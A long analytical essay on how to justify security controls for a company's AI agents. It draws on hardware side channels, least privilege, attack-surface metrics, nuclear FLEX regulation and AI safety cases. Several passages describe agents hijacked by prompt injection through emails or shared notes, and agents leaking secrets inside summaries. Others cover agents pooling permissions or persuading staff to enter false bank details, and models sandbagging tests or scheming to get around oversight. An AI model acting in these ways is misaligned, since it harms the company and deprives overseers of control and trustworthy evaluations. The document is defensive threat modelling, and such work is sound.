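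Google's Chrome browser runs code from strangers' websites, and it had relied partly on programming-language rules to keep one site's code away from another's data. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) describes how engineers wrote separate protections for the different variants of the Spectre attack, but could think of nothing that stopped one variant. Chrome eventually put each site's code in a separate process, so that the hardware would keep the sites apart. Researchers kept finding related attacks. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) describes leaking kernel data through a processor component that nobody had explored for this purpose, and *Penetrating Shields* (2023) refers to "a plethora" of such attacks. The attackers were people, but the sequence looks much like the nearest unblocked strategy pattern.

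These cases are strong evidence that a threat model can seem complete to experts for decades and still omit something important, but weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen the attacks. Kocher named cache hits as a source of timing differences and advised people to study any channel that could carry information out of a secure area. Lipp and colleagues write that industry and academia had known about leaks from hardware optimisations for more than twenty years and had accepted them as a necessary evil. A researcher at Google found Meltdown independently, which suggests that by then competent people could discover the attack. Famous failures are also a biased sample, because people don't publish a paper each time a threat model proves good enough.

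### Removing assumptions instead of adding locks

Coral, the security professional in MIRI's dialogue, distinguishes ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one, from the security mindset, which also means asking which assumptions the defence depends on and trying to reduce them. She does not want as many controls as possible, though someone who accepts the four premises might.

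Her main example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid might hide the file in a protected part of the disk, then encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. Amber thinks this is safer because a thief would have to steal two things. Coral asks why Amber doesn't use seven keys in seven places. Somebody who can read one hidden key has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and the code that hides the fourth key may contain the bug that lets them in. Coral would store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to calculate from the password but practically impossible to reverse. A thief who reads the file still can't log in with it, so the defence no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

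The dialogue is therefore a poor argument for piling up layers of defence. Coral compares that approach to an amateur applying twenty home-made codes in a row, which an intern at the US National Security Agency would crack in an afternoon. She wants one main defence that is "supposed to just work", and welcomes others if they do not make the system harder to understand or give attackers more to attack. In the password example, she still restricts access to the file in case someone secretly breaks the hash, and mixes random text into each password before hashing in case a user chose a weak one. Neither measure assumes a specific attacker, but each has a stated reason, unlike the computing cap.

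Coral also calls for those reasons to be stated as claims people can check, so that an engineer who doubts the result can say which claim is wrong. "Nobody can guess the password" becomes the claim that every password has at least 50 bits of randomness and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. The limit on guesses becomes three claims: each connection allows one guess a second, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker uses fewer than 300,000 connections. Together these allow fewer than 800 billion guesses, against about a million billion equally likely passwords.

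In an aside from the dialogue, Yudkowsky gives an AI example that resembles the computing cap. He argues that developers should have an AI measure its own improvement and stop after a set amount until a programmer has checked it, so that they don't have to guess how fast it might improve. The company could defend a cap on the same grounds if an agent could do no serious harm before reaching the limit and somebody reviewed its work before it continued. The existing cap doesn't qualify because it resets every day whether or not anyone has reviewed the agent's work.

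Passwords are a convenient example because hashing is such a neat solution. The mail agent, by contrast, has to read messages from strangers to do its job, so no design can remove the need to handle hostile text. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral allows that a careful person building a very simple internet-connected system might manage with standard defences and well-checked software. She worries much more about systems so new that their builders must invent their own best practices. Two hundred AI agents are probably closer to the second case, although the machines and networks they run on are not new.

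### Keeping generic controls and safety margins

A moderate conclusion from the four premises is that the company should keep some generic controls and a margin for error, because the list is incomplete. Meltdown is an encouraging example. Researchers had already built KAISER, which changes the operating system to hide almost all of the kernel's memory from ordinary programs. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains that they meant it to stop attackers from finding out where the kernel keeps its data. Lipp and colleagues tested KAISER against Meltdown and found that it stopped the leak except in a few small areas of memory that have to stay visible. They urged everyone to install it immediately.

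So a control can stop an attack its designers had never heard of. Pruners can reply that KAISER answered a named threat from the start and would have survived any review. KAISER also did nothing against Spectre.

Safety margins can help without solving the problem. Kocher considered adding random delays to hide the timing of a calculation. In his example, delays that varied by around a second would raise the number of measurements an attacker needed from 1,000 to about 10 million. Few attackers could collect that many, but cryptographers usually want a much larger margin, and the delays would slow every legitimate user by several seconds. He preferred to disguise each message with a secret random number before the calculation, so the attacker would not know what the computer was working on.

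Generic controls also depend on assumptions. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, timing attacks are extremely powerful because they work even when the victim is isolated in its own virtual machine, since the attacker only has to measure response times. A more serious difficulty for the moderate conclusion is that almost any control might stop some unlisted attack. No observation could refute that claim, which is the kind of claim Herley complains about. Because the company has a fixed budget, it needs some way to rank generic controls, such as by how many different kinds of attack each would interrupt. Isolating the agents from the payroll system would rank high by that measure, and the cap would rank lower because it affects only attacks that need a lot of computing.

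### Whether outside controls have a ceiling

Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion, that no set of outside controls will hold a sufficiently capable AI. On Arbital he compares security that stops a little brother from reading your files, security that stops a major government, and security that stops a superintelligence from getting what it wants. He thinks humans cannot achieve the last kind, and would find it very hard to know if they had. Strengthening a control does not help if the AI can bypass it, and the people who read the AI's messages may give it a way to do so.

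He therefore wants developers to work on the AI itself. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* separates three approaches. Directing an AI means making it want the right things. Limiting it means getting it not to think or act in areas where its developers have not made it safe. Opposing it means trying to stop it from doing harm it would otherwise do, for example by cutting it off from the internet. Yudkowsky would design the AI as if every opposing measure had failed, then add them as a fallback, including a big red lever that cuts the power. On this view, the company can keep the cap but must not rely on it.

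Even if control fails above some level of capability, the argument does not establish where that level is. Google DeepMind also expects in its roadmap that control will fail against vastly superintelligent AI, but it is still developing controls for its current systems. Control might also work on more capable systems if their task is narrow enough. Yudkowsky suggests that the best candidate for containment would be something like a machine that checks mathematical proofs and can send out only 20 bits, which allows about a million different answers. Such a machine would be too limited for ordinary office work.

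Christiano questioned how much of the security analogy applies to AI. He found it reasonable to assume that a system built to maximise something might do so extremely well, but "considerably more speculative" to assume that training a model to do impressive things may produce a malicious superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that evolution, a simple process of trial and selection, had produced humans, whose goals differ from the reproductive success it selected for. The strong conclusion depends heavily on who is right, since a limit on control matters much less if capable models rarely turn against their operators.

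Directing a model is also difficult in practice, because somebody has to confirm that it has the right goals, and a model with other goals might behave well while people were checking. Outside controls are most useful in that case, as long as the model is not capable enough to defeat them. The company in the example buys its models from a developer and has little say in their goals, but it can decide which systems they access and refuse any use that would be safe only if its staff could outthink the model.

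## The case for giving the adversary fewer ways to act

People who hold the third position start with what the agents can reach, and would cut any features, connections and permissions that the agents don't need. If the team disconnects the web-search tool that hardly anyone uses, instructions hidden on a web page can no longer reach an agent through it, and an agent can no longer use it to send data out. Disconnecting the tool also blocks attacks through it that nobody has thought of, which makes this approach attractive against an adversary who may be smarter than the team.

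### Design principles from 1975

Much of this view comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial about shared computers. They wrote that a secure system has to prevent all unauthorised use of information, and that to prove it does, "one must demonstrate that every possible threat has been anticipated." Nobody knew how to do that, and testers had found ways to get at forbidden information on many general-purpose systems. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious, three of which are central to the case for giving the adversary fewer ways to act.

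*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Flaws that allow unwanted access don't show up in normal use, because normal users never try to get in that way. Engineers have to look for these flaws by reading the software line by line, which works only if the software is small.

*Fail-safe defaults* means denying access unless stated conditions are met. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. Denying access by default makes mistakes easier to notice. If the mail agent's list of permitted folders omits one it needs, the agent fails and somebody complains. If the team lists forbidden folders instead and forgets payroll, the mistake is harder to notice because the agent still appears to work.

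*Least privilege* means giving every program and user only the privileges their job requires. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to investigate if a privilege is misused.

Unnecessary permissions are also easier to identify than unnecessary controls. As Herley argued, no observation can show that a control is unnecessary, but the company can test whether work depends on a permission by withdrawing it and waiting for complaints. The wait may be long, since an agent might need a permission only for the annual accounts.

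Working out what an agent can reach is harder than reading its list of permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with the question of whether a user called O'Hara could ever access file X. The answer depends on whether O'Hara has access now, can change who has access, can change who may change it, and so on. Likewise, an agent that can't open the payroll file but can edit the settings that control agents' permissions can give itself access and then open the file.

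Another of their principles is to minimise what users share, because anything shared is a possible path for information between them. Suppose the mail agent reads messages from strangers, the payment agent pays suppliers, and both write to the same notes. Each agent may have sensible permissions, yet a stranger's instructions could reach the payment agent through the notes.

### Listing what is allowed

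Marcus Ranum, who built early firewalls, put the argument for fail-safe defaults more bluntly in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). He used the term "default permit" for the usual practice of allowing everything except what somebody has listed as bad. A typical antivirus package of the time detected more than 75,000 viruses, while he had about 30 programs he wanted to run on his computer. He thought it easier to list the 30 and block the rest, which is called default deny. A list of wanted programs also doesn't need updating whenever somebody writes a new virus.

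Ranum gives two examples from his own work. A client with an online banking site wanted to divert known attacks before they reached it. Ranum persuaded the client to list all correctly formed requests instead and divert everything else to a locked-down server. He reports that the site held up well, though he had no similar site to compare it with. In 1994 he also wrote a program to search a firewall's logs. The first version looked for entries he knew to be bad. The second discarded entries he knew to be uninteresting and reported the rest, which included errors he would never have thought to look for. The company could try the second approach with its agents' logs, although two hundred agents doing varied work might leave far too much to read.

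Default deny also weakens the nearest unblocked strategy. If the support agent that was trying to reduce open tickets can close one only after the customer presses a button marked "solved", it can no longer close tickets by rewording its thank-you message. It can still misuse the actions that remain on the list, and might start pestering customers to press the button.

Executives told Ranum that their networks were too complicated for anyone to list every program in use. He replied that people who have no idea what their technology is doing can't plan for growth or disasters either. His reply is fair for programs but less so for agents, which companies buy partly to handle requests that nobody specified in advance. A security team can list the tools and records an agent is allowed to use, but it would struggle to list the sentences the agent is allowed to write.

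### Measuring an attack surface

When two systems differ in several ways, it may not be obvious which gives an attacker more to work with. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, proposed a way to measure this, building on Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*. The earlier report counts three kinds of resource:

- Entry and exit points are the methods, or small units of program code, that receive data from outside or send data out.
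- Channels are the connections an attacker can use, such as an open network port.
- Untrusted data items are stored items, such as files, through which an attacker can pass data in or get data out.

Each resource then gets a weight equal to the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort needed to access it. For a method, the damage depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights needed to reach it. The attack surface is three separate sums of these weights, one each for methods, channels and data items.

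Suppose the company has a server for suppliers' documents. Staff log in to an upload page, and the server still runs an old file-transfer service set up for a supplier the company no longer uses. Under the 2007 report's weights for mail servers, a method scores 5 for damage if it has full control of the machine and 3 if it has an ordinary user's privileges. The effort is 3 if the attacker must log in and 1 if not. Each channel open to everyone counts as 1. Each file scores 1 for damage, divided by 5 if only the machine's administrator can use it and by 1 if anybody can.

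| Resource | Upload page | Old file-transfer service | Total before removal | Total after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 12 × 3/3 = 12 | 6 × 5/1 = 30 | 42 | 12 |
| Channels | 1 × 1/1 = 1 | 1 × 1/1 = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Data items | 10 × 1/5 = 2 | 4 × 1/1 = 4 | 6 | 2 |

The old service has a third of the methods but accounts for 71% of the method score, because its methods are powerful and anyone can reach them. Defenders could see that removing the service would help without knowing of any flaw in it.

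Manadhata and colleagues compared two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus, with about 33,000 and 34,000 lines of relevant code. Cyrus scored lower, and so better, on methods (384 against 522) and data items (66.5 against 72.1). Courier's published counts and weights for methods add up to only about 474, not 522, but the ranking stays the same. Courier did better on channels (2.25 against 3.25) because Cyrus had an extra port where users could edit their mail-sorting rules. Closing that port would have brought Cyrus down to 2.25 as well. The metric does not combine the three scores, so a buyer still has to decide which kind of exposure matters most.

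The weights are a matter of judgement, and sometimes the result depends on them. In a comparison of two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD had the smaller method score when the researchers gave privilege levels values that were close together, and the larger one when the values were far apart. But removing a service from a single system lowers the score whichever weights the team chooses, because every weight is positive.

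A low score does not mean that a system has few flaws, and the metric does not cover side channels. A score based on an outsider's access can also be too low for an insider. The upload page's methods score only 12 because an outsider first needs a login. An agent with a staff account already has one, so its effort drops from 3 to 1 and the same methods score 36.

Some evidence suggests that exposure matters more than the total amount of code. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) describes a trial on Windows 8 that used crash records to estimate which program files belonged to the attack surface. The estimate picked out 48.4% of the files, and these contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. Some of that concentration may be because people look for flaws where programs crash. But if the estimate is roughly right, deleting the other half of the files would have removed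 only about one known vulnerability in twenty.

### The part that has to be correct

The trusted computing base is the part of a system that must be correct for security to hold, and "trusted" here means only that everything else depends on it.

Saltzer and Schroeder give a simple example of a trusted computing base, though they don't use the term. Several programs share one computer, and a hardware register holds the starting point and length of the running program's memory. The hardware checks every attempt to use memory against these two numbers. Only the supervisor program may change them, and a switch in the processor records whether the supervisor is running. The other programs can't read each other's memory, even if they are hostile or full of mistakes, but the isolation fails if the supervisor sets the wrong numbers. The trusted computing base is therefore the supervisor and the hardware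 that checks memory use, and engineers can confirm the isolation without reading any other program.

Keeping this part small means there is less code to read and fewer ways for its pieces to interfere with one another. Ten components form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950. If the part is small enough, people can inspect all of it and may be able to prove mathematically that the code matches its specification, though such a proof could still miss side channels.

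Nobody can inspect a large language model in this way, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers instead of readable instructions. A team that follows the principle will keep the model out of the trusted computing base. For example, a short program can enforce the limit of 1,000 possible messages from the invoice agent to the payment system. That limit depends on the program, the machine it runs on and whoever can change either of them. If the company instead relies only on a second model to spot improper requests, that model has to catch every one.

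### When removing code backfires

Software developers have tried to apply the same idea with tools that automatically strip unneeded code from programs. The results give good reason to doubt that a smaller program is always safer.

Many systems stop an attacker who finds a flaw from running new code, but the attacker may still be able to do damage by stringing together short fragments of code already in the program. Developers of several tools that strip unneeded code from programs had counted these fragments and treated a drop in their number as a sign of better security. In *Is Less Really More?*, Brown and Pande (2019) used two such tools to make 21 stripped versions of 13 programs. The number of fragments fell in all 21, but in 12 of them most of the fragments were not in the original program.

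New fragments appear because the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, arranges the remaining code differently after some is removed. In one function of libcurl, a data-transfer library, removing eight lines of source code eliminated one fragment and created two.

An attacker cares about what the fragments can do together. In four of the 21 versions, they could do more than before by at least one of Brown and Pande's measures. The most heavily stripped version of libcurl had 40% fewer fragments, yet they covered 10 of the 11 kinds of operation needed for a practical attack, up from 9. All four versions came from libcurl or Bftpd, a file-transfer server. The researchers aggressively stripped the study's nine small command-line programs, and none of them gained a new kind of operation.

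A larger comparison four years later, *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023), was also discouraging. It tested ten tools on 20 programs. On the ten more complex programs, only 22% of attempts produced a version that could complete a basic performance test. The researchers then ran the working versions alongside the originals to check whether they had lost what they were supposed to lose and still did what they should. Only 13% of all attempts passed. The tools succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts to remove code that no user could need, but in only 6 of 180 attempts to remove features that some users need and others don't.

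The tools made little difference on most measures of how useful the remaining fragments were, but they did move the fragments around. In 109 of 136 stripped versions, no fragment was still at its old address, so an attack built for the original program would fail unless the attacker adapted it. Brown and colleagues could not measure how many undiscovered flaws the tools had removed along with the code. Removing those flaws is the benefit that matters most to people worried about unlisted attacks.

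Both studies count what an attacker could use after finding a flaw, whereas shutting down the old file-transfer service may remove the flaw itself. They are therefore weaker evidence against disconnecting whole services than against stripping code from inside a program. They are still a reason to check what a removal has changed. Withdrawing a permission may change how people work, even though it leaves machine code as it was. If the mail agent can no longer open a folder it needs, a busy employee might give it a personal login with access to everything.

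### Permissions for AI agents

*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) distinguishes an AI agent's affordances from its permissions. An affordance is something in the agent's surroundings that lets it affect the world, such as a network connection. A permission is authorisation to use an affordance. A company could remove an agent's affordance by disconnecting the payment system, or leave the system connected and withdraw the agent's permission to pay.

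Their method begins with a test whose questions resemble the agent's real work. The team collects the wrong answers and works out which affordances and permissions the agent would need to act on each one. It then withdraws those that the right action does not need.

In one example, an intelligence agency has an AI assistant that handles 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing. Only some lines have classification markings. An analyst who is cleared only for secret material asks for a summary. The assistant should leave the unmarked lines out of the summary, suggest markings for a human to review, and tell the analyst. It would be wrong to mark all the unmarked lines top secret, mark them all unclassified, or include them as they are.

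The paper lists ten permissions the assistant might have. Removing two of them, adding markings to the notes and summarising unmarked lines, blocks all three wrong responses and still allows the right one. The team does not need to know whether the assistant would choose a wrong response through confusion or bad intentions.

The example is hypothetical, and the researchers did not test a model on it. They assume that the agency can enforce the restrictions, and they acknowledge that the test questions may be unrealistic or miss some situations. The method therefore replaces some of the risk of overlooking an attack with the risk of overlooking a test question. It can still block an attack that nobody listed if the attack requires a permission the team withdraws.

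Enforcement is also harder than it looks in the example. The assistant has to read the top-secret lines to suggest markings, and it has to write to the analyst to be useful. With both permissions, it could slip secrets into an ordinary-looking summary. The agency could divide the work between two assistants. One would read everything but send its suggested markings only to a reviewer with top-secret clearance. The other would write for the analyst, and a simple program would give it only the lines already marked secret or below. Neither assistant could then leak top-secret lines to the analyst on its own, but the agency would have to run two systems and keep them from communicating.

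### The access a useful agent needs

Some dangerous permissions have to stay because an agent needs them to do its job. Suppose the company's invoice agent handles 500 invoices a week. Of these, 440 match an order and an account on file, 40 require a question to the supplier, and 20 contain new bank details. A staff member needs 15 minutes for each invoice the agent can't finish.

| What the agent may do | Staff time per week | Harm it could still do |
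|---|---|---|
| Approve payments, write to suppliers and change bank details | None | Send the company's money to any account |
| Approve payments and write to suppliers | 5 hours | Pay a false invoice to an account on file, or reveal information in a message |
| Approve or refuse payments only | 15 hours | Pay a false invoice to an account on file, or refuse a genuine one |

Withdrawing the agent's right to change bank details seems well worth the five hours of staff time it would take each week. It would block any scheme that needs the agent to change an account number, whether the scheme starts with a forged letter, an instruction hidden in an email or a goal of the agent's own. Stopping the agent from writing to suppliers would take another ten hours, probably for a smaller benefit. To remove the last of the risk, the company would have to withdraw the agent's right to approve payments.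 At three minutes for each routine invoice, staff would spend 22 more hours a week on approvals, and the agent would have little left to do.

An agent may also get around a missing permission by asking someone who has it. The employee who now enters 20 new account numbers a week could believe a convincing message from the agent and enter a false number. The agent is in a weaker position than if it could change the number itself, but its reach includes the people around it.

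Under least privilege, the computing cap is a limit on a permission, so the team can ask how much computing each job needs before anyone names a threat. The records of exceptions should contain most of the answer. If 190 agents never need more than an hour a day and ten regularly need six, the team can set two limits, and most of the weekly requests will stop. But if an agent's ordinary work takes all night, least privilege gives no reason to refuse it the time. The company would then have to judge what harm the agent could do with that much computing.

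## The case for justifying controls by abilities, assumptions and outcomes

The team can judge, without naming an attack, what an agent might do with a whole night of computing. It needs a view of the agent's abilities, what else might have failed by then, and which results the company could not accept. People who hold the fourth position think these are good enough reasons for a control, provided somebody writes them down and checks them. They agree with the pruners that a cap nobody can explain should go, but they think it is a mistake to accept only a named attack as an explanation when the attacker may be better than the defenders at inventing attacks.

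### Three kinds of reason

Justifying a control by ability means specifying what the adversary can do, but not how or why it would do it. For example, if the team assumes an agent can read any message on the internal network, it has a reason to encrypt messages about salaries. The team can test the encryption by giving a test agent a day of recorded traffic and asking it what somebody earns.

Justifying a control by assumption means supposing that something the defence relies on has failed. For example, the alarm on agent activity outside the sandbox "matters if the sandbox fails", whatever flaw causes the failure. The pruners' table listed nearly the same thing, as threat T3, so the two positions are close here.

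The company can also justify a control by the outcome it must prevent, such as a single agent deleting the backups. It might then require two people to approve any deletion. To test this control, the team can copy the system, give one agent every permission that any of the agents has, and tell it to delete the backups. The company needs to define "single agent" carefully, because many of its two hundred agents may run on the same model, and copies that reason alike could pool their permissions.

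### An attacker defined by abilities

Cryptographers have reasoned from an attacker's abilities for decades. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao set out the standard version in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983). Their attacker can read, block, alter and send any message on the network, and is also a legitimate user whom others will talk to. The only limit is that the attacker cannot break the encryption.

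In a simple example, Alice encrypts a message so that only Bob can read it and writes her name on the outside. Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the same message for whoever is named there and sending it back. An attacker who intercepts Alice's message can replace her name with their own, and Bob will then send back the message encrypted for the attacker. Putting the sender's name inside the encryption prevents this. Dolev and Yao showed that the repaired version was secure against every sequence of moves open to their attacker, including ones nobody had thought of. If Alice and Bob also encrypt the message separately before adding the name, the protocol is insecure again, because the attacker can trick them into removing one layer of encryption at a time.

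This is a much stronger result than a list of blocked attacks, but it holds only if the list of abilities is right. The Dolev-Yao attacker cannot time Bob's computer, so a proof against that attacker does not cover Kocher's timing attacks. The list also has to leave some abilities out. Cryptographers can assume that nobody will break a well-chosen cipher because experts have tried for years and failed. The company has much less evidence for any limit on its agents' abilities. If it assumes that they can do anything, it can justify every control, but no control will be enough to stop them.

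### Planning without a named enemy

The US Department of Defense made a similar change in its *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), most of which it had finished before the attacks of 11 September. During the 1990s, it had sized its forces largely for two regional wars at about the same time, with Iraq and North Korea as the usual examples. The 2001 review called this "threat-based" planning and replaced it with a "capabilities-based" model, which focuses more on how an adversary might fight than on who the adversary is or where the war takes place.

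Without a named enemy, it is hard to say when a force is big enough. Paul Davis of RAND, a research organisation, addressed this problem in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002). He defines capabilities-based planning as preparing for a wide range of challenges under uncertainty, within a budget that forces planners to choose. Planners still use scenarios as test cases. They vary conditions such as warning time, enemy strength and help from allies, and look for options that do reasonably well across the whole range.

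The company could rank its generic controls in the same way. Suppose the team invents 20 quite different incidents and works through each one. If separate backups limit the damage in nine of them and the computing cap in two, the company should fund the backups first. The counts depend on which incidents the team invents, but an error in one incident matters less than it would if the whole defence were built around that incident.

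### Portable pumps for events nobody specified

The nuclear industry has tried this approach. A design-basis event is one that a plant's designers must plan for, such as a flood of a given height. For natural hazards, US rules require designers to consider the worst events recorded at the site and in the surrounding area, and to add a margin because the records are short and imprecise. More severe events are called "beyond design basis".

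On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami more than 14 metres high knocked out most of the external and internal power supplies at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Reactor fuel stays hot after a shutdown, and most plants need electricity to cool it. A year later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered every American plant to be able to cope indefinitely without its permanently installed AC power sources. The plants bought portable generators, pumps and hoses, known as FLEX equipment.

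The order became a permanent regulation, 10 CFR 50.155, in 2019. In *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), the NRC explained that such events are "unbounded", so it could not write requirements for each one. It instead asked plants to assume a damage state in which they have lost all alternating current and normal access to the water that carries heat away. The NRC chose this state because many different disasters could lead to it and it immediately threatens the essential safety functions. Plants must be able to keep or restore cooling for the reactor core and the spent fuel pool, and protect the containment, at every reactor on the site at once.

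Several members of the public wanted the NRC to name events in the rule, including cyberattacks on the electric grid, explosions in nearby gas lines and disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field. The NRC declined, and it accepted that the equipment would not be enough for some events, such as a meteorite strike. Plants have contingency plans for conditions somewhat worse than those assumed. If the batteries are lost too, for example, staff start a pump by hand and read instruments with portable meters.

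Operators also had to show that their staff could carry out the plans in time. They calculated how long each urgent step could take before the fuel was in danger, then timed people in simulators or walked them through the work. A plant could therefore fail a test even though nobody had specified the disaster.

### The price of a justified control

The NRC is limited in what equipment it can add to existing plants. Under *Backfitting* (10 CFR 50.109, eCFR), a new requirement must substantially increase overall protection, and the increase must justify the direct and indirect costs. The analysis can include the change's specific objectives and its effect on the plant's complexity, both of which people who want to prune controls would want to know.

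However, if a measure is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the commission must impose it without this analysis. Cost can then influence only the choice between ways of reaching that level of protection. According to the NRC's history, a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it was ambiguous about whether costs counted in deciding what was adequate.

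The NRC issued the FLEX order under the exception, as necessary for adequate protection given the uncertainty about extreme events, so nobody had to show that the pumps were worth their price. The 2019 rule's estimated industry-wide cost of $7.2 million is a poor guide to that price, because the plants had already done most of the work under the order. FLEX is therefore a good example of a regulator acting without a named threat, but not of a generic control passing a cost test.

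Other proposals did have to pass one. The NRC's staff wanted the 2019 rule to make plants protect their FLEX equipment against floods and earthquakes, using the updated estimates that the plants had been preparing since 2012. They also wanted to require drills, more specific training and a single organised response. Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), a law firm's account, reports that three of the five commissioners rejected these requirements in January 2019. The majority found no basis for concluding that they would substantially increase protection. It noted that the NRC could still order changes at individual plants through a separate process, and it preferred to set the required result and let each operator choose the method. According to the final rule, existing guidance already called for drills every eight years, so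 making them compulsory would add little.

The two dissenters thought the majority had weakened the main reform. In a letter to a senator published by the NRC (2019), Commissioner Jeff Baran wrote that the equipment must be protected from "entirely predictable natural hazards" so that it works when needed. He added that the commission had repeatedly and unanimously found the updated standards necessary for adequate protection, and that case-by-case changes were never meant to replace them. Stephen Burns, the other dissenter, wrote that the final rule would "significantly weaken" the agency's most enduring response to Fukushima, as quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation*, a statement from a campaign group that opposed the decision, reports that under the new estimates about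 two thirds of US plants faced flood hazards beyond their original design.

Much of the disagreement is about which test applied. Baran believed that protecting the pumps from a bigger flood was part of adequate protection, so its cost didn't matter. The majority believed the FLEX order had already secured adequate protection, so each addition had to be justified against its cost. The majority's case is reasonable for the drills, which plants were carrying out anyway. It is weaker for the floods, because high water could disable both the installed power supply and the portable pumps meant for use when that supply fails.

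The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents. A company may keep logs in case of incidents it cannot foresee, then store them on a server the agents can write to. The reason for keeping the logs is sound, but an agent that causes an incident could also erase them.

### Using a general control to retire a specific one

Justifying controls by outcome can also lead to fewer controls. Since 2009, the NRC had required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a specific threat, a large airliner hitting the building. NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) set that requirement to expire in one year, partly because 10 CFR 50.155 already requires plans for losing large areas of a plant to fire or explosion, whatever the cause. The immediate reason was a presidential order to put expiry dates on regulations.

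Objectors replied that those plans help only after the impact, while the 2009 rule influenced how designers laid out the plant. The NRC agreed that the two rules have slightly different objectives, but said the 2009 rule had never been necessary for adequate protection. The company would face the same question if it dropped its mail filter on the grounds that the ban on new software stops malware from any source. A hidden instruction in an email can also make an agent leak a document, which the ban doesn't prevent.

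The NRC may soon rely more on likelihood. NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting, proposes classifying events by how often the initiating event occurs. Events in the lowest category would get no regulatory treatment unless a regulation requires their evaluation. Engineers can estimate such frequencies for floods, at least roughly. Nobody has a comparable figure for an agent that chooses when to act and could wait until the pumps are out for repair.

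### Arguing from what a model cannot do

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators have long asked for them from nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms. Joshua Clymer and colleagues applied the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). Their simplest argument, inability, is that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. If that is true, the developer does not have to determine the model's goals.

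One way to argue that a model is unable to cause harm is to start from possible attacks. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Arthur Goemans and colleagues list several ways a model could contribute to serious cyberattacks. They design proxy tasks for each and use the model's failure at those tasks as evidence that it could not do the harm. The argument does not cover routes to harm that the list omits.

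In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), a team led by Mary Phuong at Google DeepMind reasoned that a model secretly working against its developer would need the ability to understand its own situation and the ability to get around oversight, whatever its plan. They wrote eleven tests of the first ability and five of the second, and argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through such scheming. None of the leading models they tested showed a worrying level of either ability. This kind of argument can cover plans that nobody has listed, as long as every dangerous plan requires those abilities.

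An argument that a model lacks an ability can be wrong because the model might have failed a test on purpose, or because the testers did not give it the right tools or enough attempts. The argument also stops applying when a better model arrives. The 2025 result applies to models that developers have since replaced with far more capable ones. A safety case that relied on OpenAI's models being unable to leave their test sandbox would have been wrong.

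Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, published in October 2025, combined moderate confidence that its model Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals with limits on what the model could do and the monitoring around it. It put the risk at very low but not completely negligible. An argument like this gives controls a purpose, because each one can be tied to a claim that might turn out to be false. A developer that says its model cannot find new software flaws can keep the sandbox alarm for when that stops being true, and retest the alarm with every new model.

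### Can any control pass?

One objection is that this position could justify any control. Anybody can defend the computing cap by saying that it "matters if the other controls fail". With five controls, the other four can fail in 15 different combinations, and the cap might help in a few of them. Herley's complaint about claims that nobody can refute applies here too. Four conditions make such reasons harder to abuse.

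The reason for a control has to state a specific failure and the harm that would follow. The NRC, for example, told plants which supplies would be missing and which functions they had to preserve, rather than telling them to prepare for "something worse than expected".

The team must also simulate the failure in a test whose result could count against the control. On a copy of the system, they switch off the safeguard that is assumed to have failed and compare what happens with and without the control. Without this comparison, they may credit the control with preventing damage that something else prevented.

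Each control needs an owner who runs the test and can explain what the control is for. After the engineer who wrote the cap left, nobody knew its purpose. Someone other than the owner should set the test's pass mark, as with named threats.

Finally, each control needs a review date or an event that triggers a review. The 2019 nuclear rule includes such events. Once a plant has permanently removed the fuel from a reactor, it no longer needs plans for cooling the core, and once the last fuel has left the storage pool, all the requirements end. The company also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody carries out the review. It can let cheap controls against small harms lapse, but letting the backup rule lapse would be reckless. That rule should stay until somebody makes a case for removing it.

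| Control | Stated failure | Test | Owner | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of salary messages | An agent can read all internal traffic | Give a test agent a day of traffic and ask for a salary | Payroll manager | When the network changes |
| Alarm outside the sandbox | The sandbox has an unknown flaw | Open a gap and run a test agent outside | Head of security | With each new model |
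| Two people approve deletion of backups | One agent has every agent's permissions | Tell it to delete a copy of the backups | Head of operations | Every year |

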